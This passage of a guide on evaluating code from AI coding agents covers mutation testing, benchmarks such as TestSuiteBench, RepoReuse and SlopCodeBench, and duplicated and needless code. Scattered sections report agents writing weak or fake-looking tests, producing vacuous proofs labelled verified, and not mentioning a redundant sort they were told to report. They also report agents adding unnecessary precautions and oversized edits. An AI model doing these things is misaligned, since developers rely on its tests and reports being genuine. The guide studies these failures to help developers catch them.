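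Hora and Robbes counted all new mocks, including sensible ones, so their figures don't measure how many were excessive. They recommend putting guidance on mocking in the instruction files that agents read. For the invoice application, the developer might allow mocks of outside services but not of the project's own code.

### Measuring a set of tests by breaking the program

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool or an agent makes many copies of a working program, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if the test fails when run on it, and a mutant that passes every test survives.

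Mutation score = mutants killed ÷ all mutants

Take a correct version of the function that puts quotation marks around awkward fields:

```python
def quote(field):
    if "," in field or '"' in field:
        return '"' + field.replace('"', '""') + '"'
    return field
```

By convention, a quotation mark inside a quoted field is written twice, and `replace` does this. Suppose the agent has written two tests. One checks that `Acme` comes back unchanged, and the other that `Smith, Jones & Co.` comes back inside quotation marks. Both pass, and together they run every line of the function. Now the developer has a tool make ten mutants:

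| Fault in the mutant | Result |
|---|---|
| Never adds quotation marks | Killed |
| Always adds quotation marks | Killed |
| Adds them only if the field has both a comma and a quotation mark | Killed |
| Ignores commas | Killed |
| Ignores quotation marks | Survives |
| Doesn't double the marks inside the field | Survives |
| Deletes the marks inside the field | Survives |
| Doubles only the first mark inside the field | Survives |
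| Notices a quotation mark only at the start of the field | Survives |
| Notices a comma only if a space follows it | Survives |

Six of the ten mutants survive, so the mutation score is 40%. The developer can use the survivors to decide what to test next. A test with `The "Old Mill" Bakery` kills five of them and raises the score to 90%. Killing the last one requires a name with no space after the comma, such as `Smith,Jones`.

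A surviving mutant doesn't always mean the tests are weak. If a tool swaps the two conditions in the second line, the function behaves exactly as before, so no test could kill that mutant.

Mutation testing reveals tests that mock away the code they should check, use overly simple inputs or check only their own setup, because these tests let mutants survive. It doesn't reveal tests whose expected value was copied from faulty code. Such a test passes on the current program and fails when a mutant changes the output, so it looks strong. The developer can find the error only by comparing the expected value with the requirement.

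### What TestSuiteBench found

Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) used mutation scores in *TestSuiteBench* to measure how well agents can test a program from its specification alone. They started with 165 open-source command-line applications, each with a working program and a large set of reference tests. For each one, an agent wrote a specification covering everything the tests checked. Other agents then wrote programs and tests from the specification, and Egashira and colleagues corrected the specification wherever it, rather than the agent, caused a failure. They repeated this until the specification accounted for fewer than 5% of the failures in the generated tests. The finished specifications had a median length of about 5,600 words.

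Up to six reference tests were chosen for each section of the specification, and an agent made mutants by altering the working program so that each chosen test would fail. The three best mutants per section were kept and refined so that as few other tests as possible would fail. This produced an average of 74 mutants per application, and 73% of them each caused exactly one reference test to fail.

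The agents had to write a full set of tests without seeing the program. Tests that wrongly failed on the original program didn't count towards the mutation score. Separately, the same agents wrote programs from the same specifications.

| Model | Mutation score | Tests that were valid | Reference tests its own programs passed | Cost of writing the tests, per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
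| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

The best agents understood the specifications well enough to build programs that passed more than 90% of the reference tests, but their own tests missed nearly half the mutants. One specification required a search command to accept several files. One mutant ignored the second file, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed it because its test supplied only one. The same application could generate a script for Elvish, a command-line shell. Another mutant generated a script for a different shell instead, and even Claude Opus 5 missed it because its test checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands.

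Part of the problem was too few tests. Claude Opus 5 wrote almost as many as the reference sets contained, while Sol wrote about 80% fewer. Both did worse on specifications with more sections, though the relationship was weak for Opus. Setting Sol to reason for longer raised its score from 31.3% to 46.5%, at about five times the cost. Adding other models' tests is only a partial remedy, since the pooled tests from Opus, Sol and Gemini killed 59% of the mutants, five points more than those from Opus alone.

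Uncertainty about the specification doesn't explain the low scores. When Egashira and colleagues also gave Sol the original program to run, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could now check the correct output for any input it tried, but it still didn't try many of the inputs that would expose the mutants. Egashira and colleagues ran this comparison only on Sol.

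A detailed specification still helps a great deal. On 30 applications with extensive documentation, Sol scored 25.5% with the detailed specification and 4.0% with the developers' documentation instead.

These mutants are unusually narrow, while many everyday bugs would break several tests at once, so a score of 55.5% does not mean that the tests would miss 45% of ordinary bugs. The reference tests score 100% only because Egashira and colleagues discarded any mutant that its intended test didn't kill. The benchmark is better suited to comparing how strong different agents' tests are, and to showing that the share of valid tests is a poor measure of their strength.

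### Asking for a better testing technique

If the tests an agent writes by default are weak, a developer might tell it to use a better method. In September 2026, Luu tried this by having Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, implement the Zstd compression format in Rust. Luu used 26 versions of the prompt, most of which named a technique or a tool, and ran each one 80 times at each of two effort levels. Luu then measured the share of programs that passed every hidden test.

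The prompt with no testing instructions did well above average. Asking for test-driven development, in which the programmer writes a failing test before the code that makes it pass, gave one of the poorer results. Agents given that instruction wrote about twice as many tests but were more likely to test only easy cases. Test-driven development also did poorly when Luu had agents implement an email standard.

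Luu went through what the agents had done and found that they rarely used the techniques properly:

| Instruction | What agents mostly did |
|---|---|
| Compare independent versions of the program | Wrote the same code twice, with the same bug in both |
| Fuzzing, or testing with random inputs | Sent random data that the program immediately rejected |
| Mutation testing | Wrote ordinary tests and changed the code only a little |
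| QuickCheck, a property-based testing tool | Checked very simple properties, and in 63 of 160 runs only one |

Fuzzing worked better when agents generated random data with a valid structure. They did so in only 10 of 160 runs, but found real bugs in half of those.

Some of the weak tests used inputs that hid the agent's mistake. Zstd reads certain bits in the reverse of the order they were written, and agents often forgot to reverse them. Their tests missed this when the test data was a palindrome such as 1001, which is the same in both directions. An input such as 1011, which becomes 1101 when reversed, would have exposed the mistake. In one run, the agent had named the reversal as a risk, worked out the correct behaviour separately and audited its code, yet it still got the order wrong and tested it with a palindrome.

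Zstd can also split data into four streams, with a table for locating each one. Several agents tested this with four identical streams, so a program that confused one stream with another would still produce the right output. A better test would give each stream different contents and a different length.

Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking. If half the programs from a condition's 80 runs passed, chance alone would typically move the result by five or six percentage points. The instruction "Make no mistakes" scored slightly above the default, although Luu couldn't find any difference in how the agents behaved. The observations about what agents did are more convincing than the ranking, but they come from one model and mostly from one program.

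A short set of instructions that Luu wrote in about two minutes scored best. In them, Luu asked agents to identify areas where subtle bugs were likely, state plausible mistakes, and choose inputs for which a mistaken version would give a different answer. Luu also asked for asymmetric examples and for randomised inputs that reach interesting parts of the program. Agents ignored some of this, and the high score may be partly luck, but the advice would have ruled out both the palindromes and the identical streams.

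### Proofs that establish very little

Some of Luu's prompts asked for formal verification, in which a tool proves that a statement holds for every possible input. Whether this is stronger than testing depends on the statement. With Verus, a verification tool for Rust, agents often assumed that some numbers lay within a range and then proved that the same numbers lay within that range. These proofs were valid but vacuous, meaning that they placed no real constraint on the program and would have stayed valid whatever the Zstd code did.

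Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, studied a related problem in Dafny, a language in which a programmer can state requirements for a function and have a verifier prove that the code meets them. They reproduced an existing system that uses Dafny as a step in writing Python, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of simple programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the results. Of the accepted results, 94.7% placed no requirement on the output, and only 1.9% contained a requirement tied to a definition in the specification.

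The 1.9% figure understates the share of useful proofs, because a promise can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition. The system's example prompt also contained no promises that did refer to one, so the result is better evidence about the label "verified" than about what the model could prove if asked.

Even a promise that refers to the specification can be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose only promise is that the result isn't negative. Code that always returns 0 satisfies this promise. In their system, where every proof had to refer to a definition in the specification, 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

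*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a simple check for one kind of vacuous proof, in which the statement to be proved is replaced with an arbitrary one and the proof is run again. If the proof still works, its assumptions probably contradict each other, since anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions. A developer can also break the program, as in mutation testing, and see whether the verifier rejects it.

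### Giving the test writer the requirements and not the code

The developer's six requirements can help the test writer as well as the agent writing the code. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) isolated this benefit in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*. A model wrote small Python functions from short, incomplete descriptions. A second model wrote tests without using the code to decide the expected results, and functions that failed went back for repair. The researchers then ran a hidden set of tests on the repaired functions.

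On the eight main tasks, 30 of the 48 first drafts had bugs:

| What the test writer had | Faulty drafts caught | Functions correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| The short description | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| The short description, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 | 42% |
| The short description and advice to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| A list of rules, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 | 100% |

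Haeri and Ghelichi repeated this with three Claude models and allowed the advice-only version an extra round of repair. That version reached 62%, while the version with explicit rules still reached 100%. People often cite this 38-point difference as the gain from giving test writers explicit rules.

The content of the rules mattered much more than the list format. Given the same rules as a paragraph, the test writer caught 27 of the 30 faulty drafts. When it had to plan its own list of cases from the short description, it caught two.

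The rules also prevented false alarms. On three tasks with trickier behaviour, tests written from advice alone rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written from the rules never did. In another comparison, a model writing general properties without the rules caught 28 of the 30 faulty drafts, but some of its tests required a function for reading Roman numerals to reject "IIII", which the rules allowed.

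The developer would probably gain less than 38 points. In the experiment, the model writing the functions could learn the rules only from the tests, whereas her coding agent already has all six requirements. The tasks were also small and chosen for their easily forgotten cases. On eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part, the models made no mistakes for the tests to catch.

Models also write better tests when they can't see the code. When Zhao, Zhou and Cohen replaced faulty code with a description of what it was meant to do, models wrote fewer tests that asserted the bug and more that exposed it. Adding the description but leaving the code visible helped much less. The models wrote these descriptions from the faulty code, so some bugs still got through. A specification written before the code avoids that problem.

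But someone who knows the code may know better where it could break. Yossi Kreinin, a programmer who commented on Luu's experiment, suggests this is one reason that writing tests first leads to easy cases. Luu found that agents were fairly good at naming risky areas when asked. So it makes sense to let the coding agent suggest inputs while a separate agent works out the expected results from the specification. Nobody has tested exactly this arrangement, and using a separate agent doesn't guarantee better results. In one of Luu's conditions, the 42 runs that used an independent agent to audit the code did worse than the others, though perhaps because they were harder cases to begin with.

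### Tests for the export

For the export, the developer should decide the expected results for permissions herself, because a mistake there could expose customers' invoices. She can leave the rest to a separate agent. Like the agent that looked for gaps in the specification, it sees only the specification, except that it also gets the names of the functions it may call. She asks it for at least one test per requirement, and for inputs on which a plausible mistake would change the result. The agent shouldn't run the program to find out what result to expect.

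When the agent returns the tests, she compares each expected value with the requirement it is meant to check. This takes less time than reading the test code line by line, and it is the only check here that catches a bug copied into a test.

Next, she checks that each test can fail. freeCodeCamp's *How to stop letting AI agents fake their own tests* recommends putting a known bug back and running the test again. In its demonstration, two tests passed on the correct program, but only one failed when the bug returned. For requirement 6, she can delete the line that writes the audit entry. If the audit test still passes, it isn't testing the audit log.

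The developer can do the same on a larger scale by having another agent write a few mutants for each requirement, without showing them to the test writer. A script should run the tests on the mutants, since Luu's agents mostly didn't carry out mutation testing when told to. She then reads only the mutants that passed every test and asks for tests that catch the ones that matter. As with held-out tests, she should set some mutants aside for a final measurement.

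## Duplicated code and how to detect it

Suppose the developer now has strong tests for all six requirements, and they all pass. She still can't tell from the tests whether the export code formats amounts with the project's existing function or with a second one that the agent wrote, because they compare results and both functions give the same results.

### Kinds of copies

Researchers call duplicated pieces of code clones and sort them into four types:

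| Type | How the copies differ |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only in spacing and comments |
| 2 | Also in names or fixed values |
| 3 | Also in a few added, removed or changed lines |
| 4 | Different code that does the same job |

People who copy and paste mostly create Types 1 and 2. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, expect language models to create mostly Type 4, which is the hardest to find. In the export, the existing function and the agent's version might look like this:

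```python
# Already in the project, used by the invoice page
def format_amount(cents):
    return f"€{cents // 100}.{cents % 100:02d}"

# Written by the agent, used by the export
def amount_to_text(cents):
    euros, rest = divmod(cents, 100)
    return "€" + str(euros) + "." + str(rest).zfill(2)
```

Both turn 12000 into €120.00, and both have the same bug. Python rounds down when it divides a negative number this way, so a refund of €2.50, stored as -250, becomes -3 euros and 50 cents and appears as €-3.50. A customer complains, and someone fixes the function behind the invoice page:

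```python
def format_amount(cents):
    sign = "-" if cents < 0 else ""
    return f"{sign}€{abs(cents) // 100}.{abs(cents) % 100:02d}"
```

The page now shows -€2.50, but the exported file still has €-3.50. All the tests pass because the new refund test covers only `format_amount` and the export's own tests contain no refunds. Searching the project for `format_amount` finds every call to it but not the copy, which has another name and shares almost no text with it.

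### How often agents reuse what exists

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called RepoReuse to measure whether coding agents reuse existing code (*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*). It has 75 chains of five programming tasks each, set in five Python libraries. For each task, the agent starts a fresh session and adds a new file with three functions, which stays in the project for later tasks. From the second task on, the description lists the functions the agent wrote earlier in the chain and encourages it to reuse them. The description never names the library's own functions, so the agent has to find those itself.

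Each turn has a reference solution that calls some existing functions, and these are the turn's targets. The benchmark has three main measures of reuse:

Recall = targets whose source code the agent read during the turn ÷ all targets

Reuse rate = targets that the new code calls ÷ all targets

Duplicated-chain rate = chains with at least one reimplemented target so far ÷ all chains

Reading one line of a target is enough to count it toward recall. A target counts as reimplemented if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions the target calls, excluding Python built-ins. Only targets that call at least three non-built-in functions can count as reimplemented.

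Suppose that in the third turn of an invented chain, the agent has to write a monthly summary of invoices, and the reference solution calls four existing functions:

| Target | Origin | Did the agent read it? | Does the new code call it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `format_amount` | Original project | No | Yes |
| `apply_filter` | Original project | Yes | No |
| `write_row` | Agent, first turn | Yes | Yes |
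| `group_by_customer` | Agent, second turn | Yes | No |

For the project's own functions, recall and reuse are both 1/2. For the agent's earlier functions, recall is 2/2 and reuse is 1/2. If `group_by_customer` calls five other functions and the new code calls four of them directly, the overlap is 80%, so the agent has reimplemented `group_by_customer`. The chain then counts as duplicated from this turn on, whatever the agent does later.

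Ma and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses each, for a total of 3,000 turns. On average, the eight combinations changed as follows:

| Measure | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Library functions the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library functions it reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Its own earlier functions it reused | 83.9% (second turn) | 69.1% |
| Chains with a reimplementation | 13.8% | 50.8% |

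The share of tests passed barely moved over the five turns.

Reuse of library functions fell by only about three points despite the large drop in reading, probably because the agents had seen how to call those functions in their own earlier files. The drop in reuse of their own functions is harder to attribute to a lack of reading, because the agents in every combination read at least 98.9% of those functions.

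The rate in the last row is cumulative, so it would rise even if agents got no worse from one turn to the next. If every turn had the same 13.8% chance of a reimplementation, about 52% of chains would have one by the fifth turn, which is close to the 50.8% observed.

In one chain of tasks in seaborn, a plotting library, an agent running DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function for the fourth task that centres a column of numbers within groups. The fifth task needed the same centring, and its description listed that function. The agent read the function in full but reimplemented the conversion, grouping and centring instead of calling it. Its file had 262 lines, while the reference solution, which called the existing function, had 68. Both passed all ten tests.

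DeepSeek-v4.1-flash reused the most code of the four models, but even in its better harness it missed 24.3% of the library targets and 13.6% of its own. A missed target isn't always a duplicate, since a good solution may not need every function that the reference solution calls. The benchmark's instructions also prohibited agents from modifying existing files, so if an existing function almost fitted, an agent couldn't extend it and may have had to write another. A developer can remove that obstacle by letting agents modify existing files.

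### What the agent knows about its earlier work

An agent in a fresh session might duplicate its earlier code because it doesn't know the code exists. Ma and colleagues tested this with one model, Qwen3.7-plus. They varied the information about earlier turns in the task description and kept the earlier files in the project in every case.

| What the description contained | Own functions reused | Chains with a reimplementation by the fifth turn | Tests passed |
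|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier turns | 30.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| A list of earlier functions and what they do | 67.8% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| The full source code of earlier files | 29.2% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

Missing information can't fully explain the duplication. When the agent had the full source, it reused no more of its own functions than when the description didn't mention them, and it rewrote slightly more.

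The list may have worked because it was short, because it came with a note encouraging the agent to reuse the listed functions, or both. The full source had no such note. All three versions included a general instruction to reuse existing code where it made sense, so that instruction alone is apparently not enough. A developer can easily supply both the list and the note.

However, agents that had the list opened about half as many files per turn as agents told nothing, and they reused fewer library functions (50.5% compared with 58.9%). If the developer lists only the functions from last week's task, the agent may look less carefully for other functions.

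### Duplication in growing programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build programs from scratch and extend them through three to eight stages. It contains 36 such problems, with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent builds a program that searches source code, which at first handles only Python files and later has to support other languages and more complex searches. At each stage, the agent sees only the new description and its own earlier code, not the tests.

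Its measure of excess code is:

Verbosity = lines that are clones or match a known wasteful pattern ÷ all lines

Verbosity rose over the stages in 75.5% of runs, mainly because of duplicated code. Duplication grew by 96% from the first stage to the last, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by 0.3%. In one program that had to read seven command-line options, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote nearly the same two branches for each option instead of one helper function for all seven. The program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages.

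Orlanski and colleagues found that agents' programs had an average verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.19 in 473 Python projects written mostly by people. Verbosity also grew about seven times as fast per stage in the agents' programs as it did per step in the human projects. This comparison is less fair because a stage adds a whole feature, while the human steps were sampled commits, which may change only a few lines.

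Verbosity improved in OpenAI's newer models, falling from 0.50 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.32 for GPT-5.5. It didn't improve in Anthropic's models between Claude Opus 4.5 (0.43) and Opus 4.7 (0.48).

When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, verbosity fell by about 28% to 36% in three OpenAI models. In two of the three, the code still got worse from stage to stage. GPT-5.5 also completed 9.2% of stages with that prompt, compared with 14.8% without it. Each model was run only once, so the prompt may not have caused this drop, but a developer who adds such a prompt should check that the software still works as well as before.

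### Duplication in real projects

Huang and colleagues looked for Type-4 clones in 617 real pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that functions with similar code or purpose get similar lists. They compared every new function with every function already in the project, after removing functions that had only been moved or renamed. A pull request's score is the highest similarity they found:

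Max Redundancy Score = similarity between the most duplicated new function and its closest existing match

The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's. The difference is sizeable, but it comes from a single project. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the number of new functions in a pull request, and a pull request with many of them has more chances of a high score. A high score also doesn't prove that two functions do the same job.

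Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on 3,858 pull requests to many Python projects. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' work contained less anger and disgust, but more joy and sadness, than comments on people's work. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less alert to duplication. That may be true, but they didn't check whether reviewers noticed particular copies, and people may just be less inclined to get angry at a program.

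Statistics on whole projects point in different directions:

- LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports an analysis of 623 million code changes by GitClear and GitKraken, which both sell tools to developers. Duplication, counted as five or more repeated lines in a row, was 81% higher than before AI tools became common. Calls to other functions in new commits had fallen by 35%. GitClear's chief executive said that the growth in duplication had slowed.
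- Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, compared projects that had adopted agents with similar projects that hadn't. In projects with no earlier AI tools, the share of duplicated lines rose by 7.9%. In those that already used an AI code editor, it fell by 0.9%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the code did become more complex in both groups.
- Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, examined 50 long-lived projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026. The median share of duplicated lines stayed near 6.4% in Java projects. In Python projects, it went from 3.4% to 4.3% and back to 3.6%.

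The last two studies come from universities and have comparison groups or repeated measurements of the same projects, so they are better evidence about whole projects than the companies' before-and-after figures. They could still miss an increase in duplication in the code that agents write. If a tenth of a project's code is new and contains twice the usual 6% of duplicated lines, the share for the whole project rises only to 6.6%. A search for repeated lines also misses most Type-4 clones.

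Marchezan and colleagues also used embeddings and found no consistent increase in similarity. But they seem to have compared newly added functions only with each other, which would miss a new function that repeats an old one. They also measured typical similarity, which can stay the same while a few more clones appear. For example, one project from 2026 had two nearly identical functions for looking up a workspace's ID, one in the main code and one in the tests.

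Agents therefore seem to duplicate a lot of code when they work alone, but established projects haven't filled up with copied code. This may be partly because people review and clean up what agents write.

### Whether duplication still matters

Programmers have long avoided duplication because changing duplicated code means finding and updating every copy. Some now argue that this matters much less when agents maintain the code, because an agent can edit ten copies almost as easily as one, and a change to one copy can't break the others. Code is also now so easy to produce that a team can regenerate a messy part instead of untangling it.

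*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a large study, gives this view some support. It followed pull requests from five agents for 90 days after projects accepted them. No agent's work needed more follow-up changes per changed line than people's work did. Projects later reversed 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by the agent Devin, compared with 11.5% for people.

We can learn little about duplication from this, though. Ninety days is short, and the rounding rule in the export might not change for a year. Kraishan also measured maintenance by counting later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. If someone fixes `format_amount` and forgets the agent's copy, the copy's file gets no commit, so the missed fix looks like low maintenance.

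Other experiments suggest that agents may not always find agent-written code easy to maintain. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of some functions in real projects and had agents write new ones. They then gave agents a further task on two versions of each project, one with the agent-written functions and one with the original human-written ones. Both versions passed the existing tests.

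Agents did worse on the agent-written version than on the human-written one in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. When agents succeeded on only one version, it was the human-written one 64% of the time. But Patel and colleagues didn't examine duplication as a cause. The clearest cause they found in the code was small differences in how functions handled errors and invalid input. The models were also from 2025 and early 2026.

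*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a failure that followed when an agent did not define shared names in one place. When the developers of a scheduling library moved it to Python 3, they defined some names once for a whole file. An agent that did the same job passed the tests without those shared names. Later code relied on them, and a task that succeeded on the developers' version failed 8 of 10 tests on the agent's. The comparison somewhat favored the developers' version, because people had written the later code to fit it.

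The argument is weakest in assuming that an agent will find all ten copies. By the fifth turn in RepoReuse, agents read only about a third of the relevant library code. An agent sent to fix refunds on the invoice page would have to suspect that a second formatter exists, then recognise it even though the two share no name or text. None of these studies measured how often agents miss a copy when they fix a bug, which would be the most direct test.

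Duplicated code probably matters only if the copies must always agree. For example, an invoice page and an export must show the same amount, so they should share the function that calculates it. Their column headings may match today, but the accountant might want different ones next year, and sharing them would make that change harder. Agents will probably get better at finding copies, but they can't tell from the code alone which ones the firm needs to keep the same.

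### Finding duplicates in the export

The easiest way to prevent duplication is to name the existing function in the specification. The developer could write, "Format amounts with `format_amount`, which the invoice page uses. Extend it if it doesn't quite fit." If she doesn't know which functions exist, she can have an agent list the ones related to invoices and choose from them.

The developer should check that whatever she names in her instructions still exists and works as described. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), agents mostly followed outdated instructions even where the existing code did something else. Codex rewrote working code to match the instructions in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code from about 4% to 91%. The developer could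 add an instruction to follow the code if it conflicts with her instructions, and to report the conflict.

Before the agent starts to write, she can also ask which existing functions it considered:

> For each function you plan to add, name the closest existing ones and explain why you can't call or extend them.

Nobody seems to have measured how well this works, and RepoReuse shows that agents often read a function and then don't use it. But the question makes the agent give a reason that the developer can judge. If it replies that it found no function for formatting amounts, she knows that its search missed `format_amount`. If it replies that `format_amount` adds a euro sign, which would stop a spreadsheet from adding up the column, its reason is good. She can then have it put the arithmetic in one function that both the page and the export call, and add the sign only on the page.

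Once the code is written, an ordinary clone detector will find copied text. The developer should run it on the whole project but check only the matches that involve new lines, since the overall duplication percentage will hardly change. A clone detector would have found the repeated branches in SlopCodeBench, but it would probably miss `amount_to_text`.

To find Type-4 clones, she can use the method from *More Code, Less Reuse* to list the few existing functions most similar to each new one. Some matches will be false. Marchezan and colleagues found a pair with a similarity of 0.8 that shared only a small piece of logic. One function checked whether all the selected viewers were image viewers, while the other added a filter for image viewers and then selected all viewers. If she has no such tool, a separate agent can describe each new function in a sentence and search the project for anything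 that does the same.

When two functions look like duplicates, a script can run both on the same inputs, including edge cases such as zero and a refund. If the results always match, one function can probably replace the other. If they differ, she has to decide whether the difference is deliberate. After the refund fix, this comparison would show -€2.50 next to €-3.50.

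## Unnecessary data transformations and other needless code

Suppose the agent's export does call `format_amount`, the project's own function. The code around the call can still do pointless work:

```python
amount = invoice.cents / 100             # 12000 becomes 120.0
text = format_amount(int(amount * 100))  # and then 12000 again
```

The first line turns whole cents into a decimal number, and the second turns it back, because `format_amount` takes cents. An invoice for €120.00 comes out right, but one for €4.35 appears in the file as €4.34. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so 4.35 times 100 gives 434.99999999999994, and `int` drops everything after the decimal point.

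An unnecessary transformation changes the form or order of data without producing any effect the specification requires. For example, an agent might convert a value to another type and back, sort a list twice, or re-encode text for no reason. Checks for errors that cannot occur are a closely related kind of needless code, although they usually don't change the data.

This failure is less well documented than missed requirements, weak tests or duplicated code. Nobody seems to have counted needless sorts and conversions in current agents' work. *A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* (2025) lists redundant steps, at 5.28%, among the most common performance problems, but it studied older models. The two clearest cases come from programmers' blog posts, and the larger studies measure related things, such as defensive code or the length of a change.

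### A padding step that could never act

Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs and almost good code* describes a change of just over 200 lines that a model wrote for a work project. It included a 24-line function that turns text from a user into a safe value for an HTTP header, one of the short fields that accompany a web page or download. The original is in Haskell, but this Python version follows the same steps:

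```python
def to_header_value(text):
    kept = [c for c in text if c >= " " and c != "\x7f"]
    kept = ["_" if c in "/\\" else c for c in kept]
    return "".join(percent_encode(c) for c in kept)

def percent_encode(c):
    if c.isascii() and (c.isalnum() or c in "!#$&+-.^_`|~"):
        return c
    return "".join("%" + pad(f"{b:X}") for b in c.encode("utf-8"))

def pad(digits):
    return "0" + digits if len(digits) < 2 else digits
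```

The function first removes control characters, such as tabs, and replaces slashes with underscores. It then writes each remaining unusual character as one or more bytes, each as a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits, so a space becomes `%20`. `pad` would add a leading zero to a single-digit code, turning a tab's code of 9 into `%09`. But the first step has already removed every character with a code below 32 (20 in hexadecimal), so every byte that reaches `pad` has two digits and `pad` never adds anything.

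The author had accepted this code because the tests covered the edge cases and the function would be easy to replace later. But the project had a mandatory statement-coverage check, which reports code that no test runs. The check failed on the branch that adds the zero because no test of the whole function could reach that branch.

If the author had just deleted the padding, `percent_encode` would have stayed correct only as long as another line removed control characters. To avoid this hidden dependency, the author used a library's URL encoder instead, which shortened the function by 15 lines, or about 8% of the whole change.

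The author admits that the model's encoding was better in one respect. The standard for these header values leaves more characters unencoded than URL encoding does, so the shorter version also makes a small unnecessary transformation by encoding characters such as the ampersand. The author hadn't collected any other examples, so the 8% isn't an estimate for agents' code in general.

### A list sorted twice

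In *Did some actual coding today*, Raisbeck, who maintains a memory tool for AI agents, tested whether agents would notice a redundant sort. When the tool searches its memories, a separate model called a reranker scores each one for relevance. The tool takes the scores in the order it sent the memories, then sorts the memories by score. Raisbeck wanted to add outside reranking services, which return results already sorted.

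Raisbeck noticed the mismatch while writing the code by hand, and changed the design so that each reranker does its own sorting. Raisbeck then set those changes aside and gave the task to Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and to Codex 5.3 and Gemini Pro 3.0 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. All three put the service's sorted results back into the original order, after which the tool's existing code sorted them again. With three memories, the data would go through these steps:

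| Step | Memories and scores |
|---|---|
| The service returns its results | C 0.9, A 0.6, B 0.2 |
| The agent's code restores the original order | A 0.6, B 0.2, C 0.9 |
| The existing code sorts by score | C 0.9, A 0.6, B 0.2 |

None of the agents mentioned the extra work. Raisbeck's standing instructions were to change only what the task needed, but also to report anything in the existing design that seemed wrong.

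This is one person's trial, with one prompt and models that are no longer the newest. The agents' choice was also defensible, since it left the existing reranker alone and sorting a short list takes almost no time. The bigger problem was that the agents didn't mention the issue, which would have left Raisbeck to discover it in review.

### Guards against failures that cannot happen

The evidence on needless defensive code is better. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 50 tasks in which the project itself ruled out a particular failure. One task was to replace `bin(x).count("1")`, which turns a number into binary text and counts the ones, with the newer `x.bit_count()`. Old versions of Python lack that method, but the project requires version 3.10 or later, which has it, so a fallback could never run. Each task also had a twin in which the failure was possible.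 The twin of this task included a note that another tool, built for Python 3.8, used copies of the same code.

Agents took unnecessary precautions in 30.2% of runs where evidence in the project ruled the failure out. They took the same kinds of precautions in 39.2% of runs on the twin tasks, where the project did not rule it out, so the evidence made only a modest difference. The rate of unnecessary precautions ranged from 12.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 48.7% for Claude Opus 5. Some of these precautions were backups or extra test runs rather than code. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, because Luo and colleagues based the tasks on situations in which agents had done more than necessary in real sessions.

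Passing tests hide this problem too. Across all 200 tasks in the benchmark, 92.7% of the runs with unnecessary precautions passed. But experienced developers who reviewed passing runs from the 50 tasks above would have accepted, without changes, only 45% of those with unnecessary precautions, compared with 78% of the others.

Agents took more notice of facts in the user's request. In another group of tasks, the request recorded a decision, such as that a version number was final, and this cut unnecessary precautions from 54.0% to 19.3%. The two groups involved different kinds of work, so where the facts appeared may not explain the difference. Still, the developer can easily add a sentence to her specification such as "Amounts are always whole cents, and the database rejects anything else."

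Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, found similar additions in bug fixes. They put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew how small the fix could be. In one case where changing a single line was enough, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including code to validate the input, convert its data types and resample a curve. Both fixes passed the same five tests.

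Most fixes were much closer to the minimum change needed. In a larger set of 8,195 working fixes by five leading models, 530 made unnecessary changes to at least half the function. Of those 530, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63.2% rebuilt the way data moved through the function instead of repairing it.

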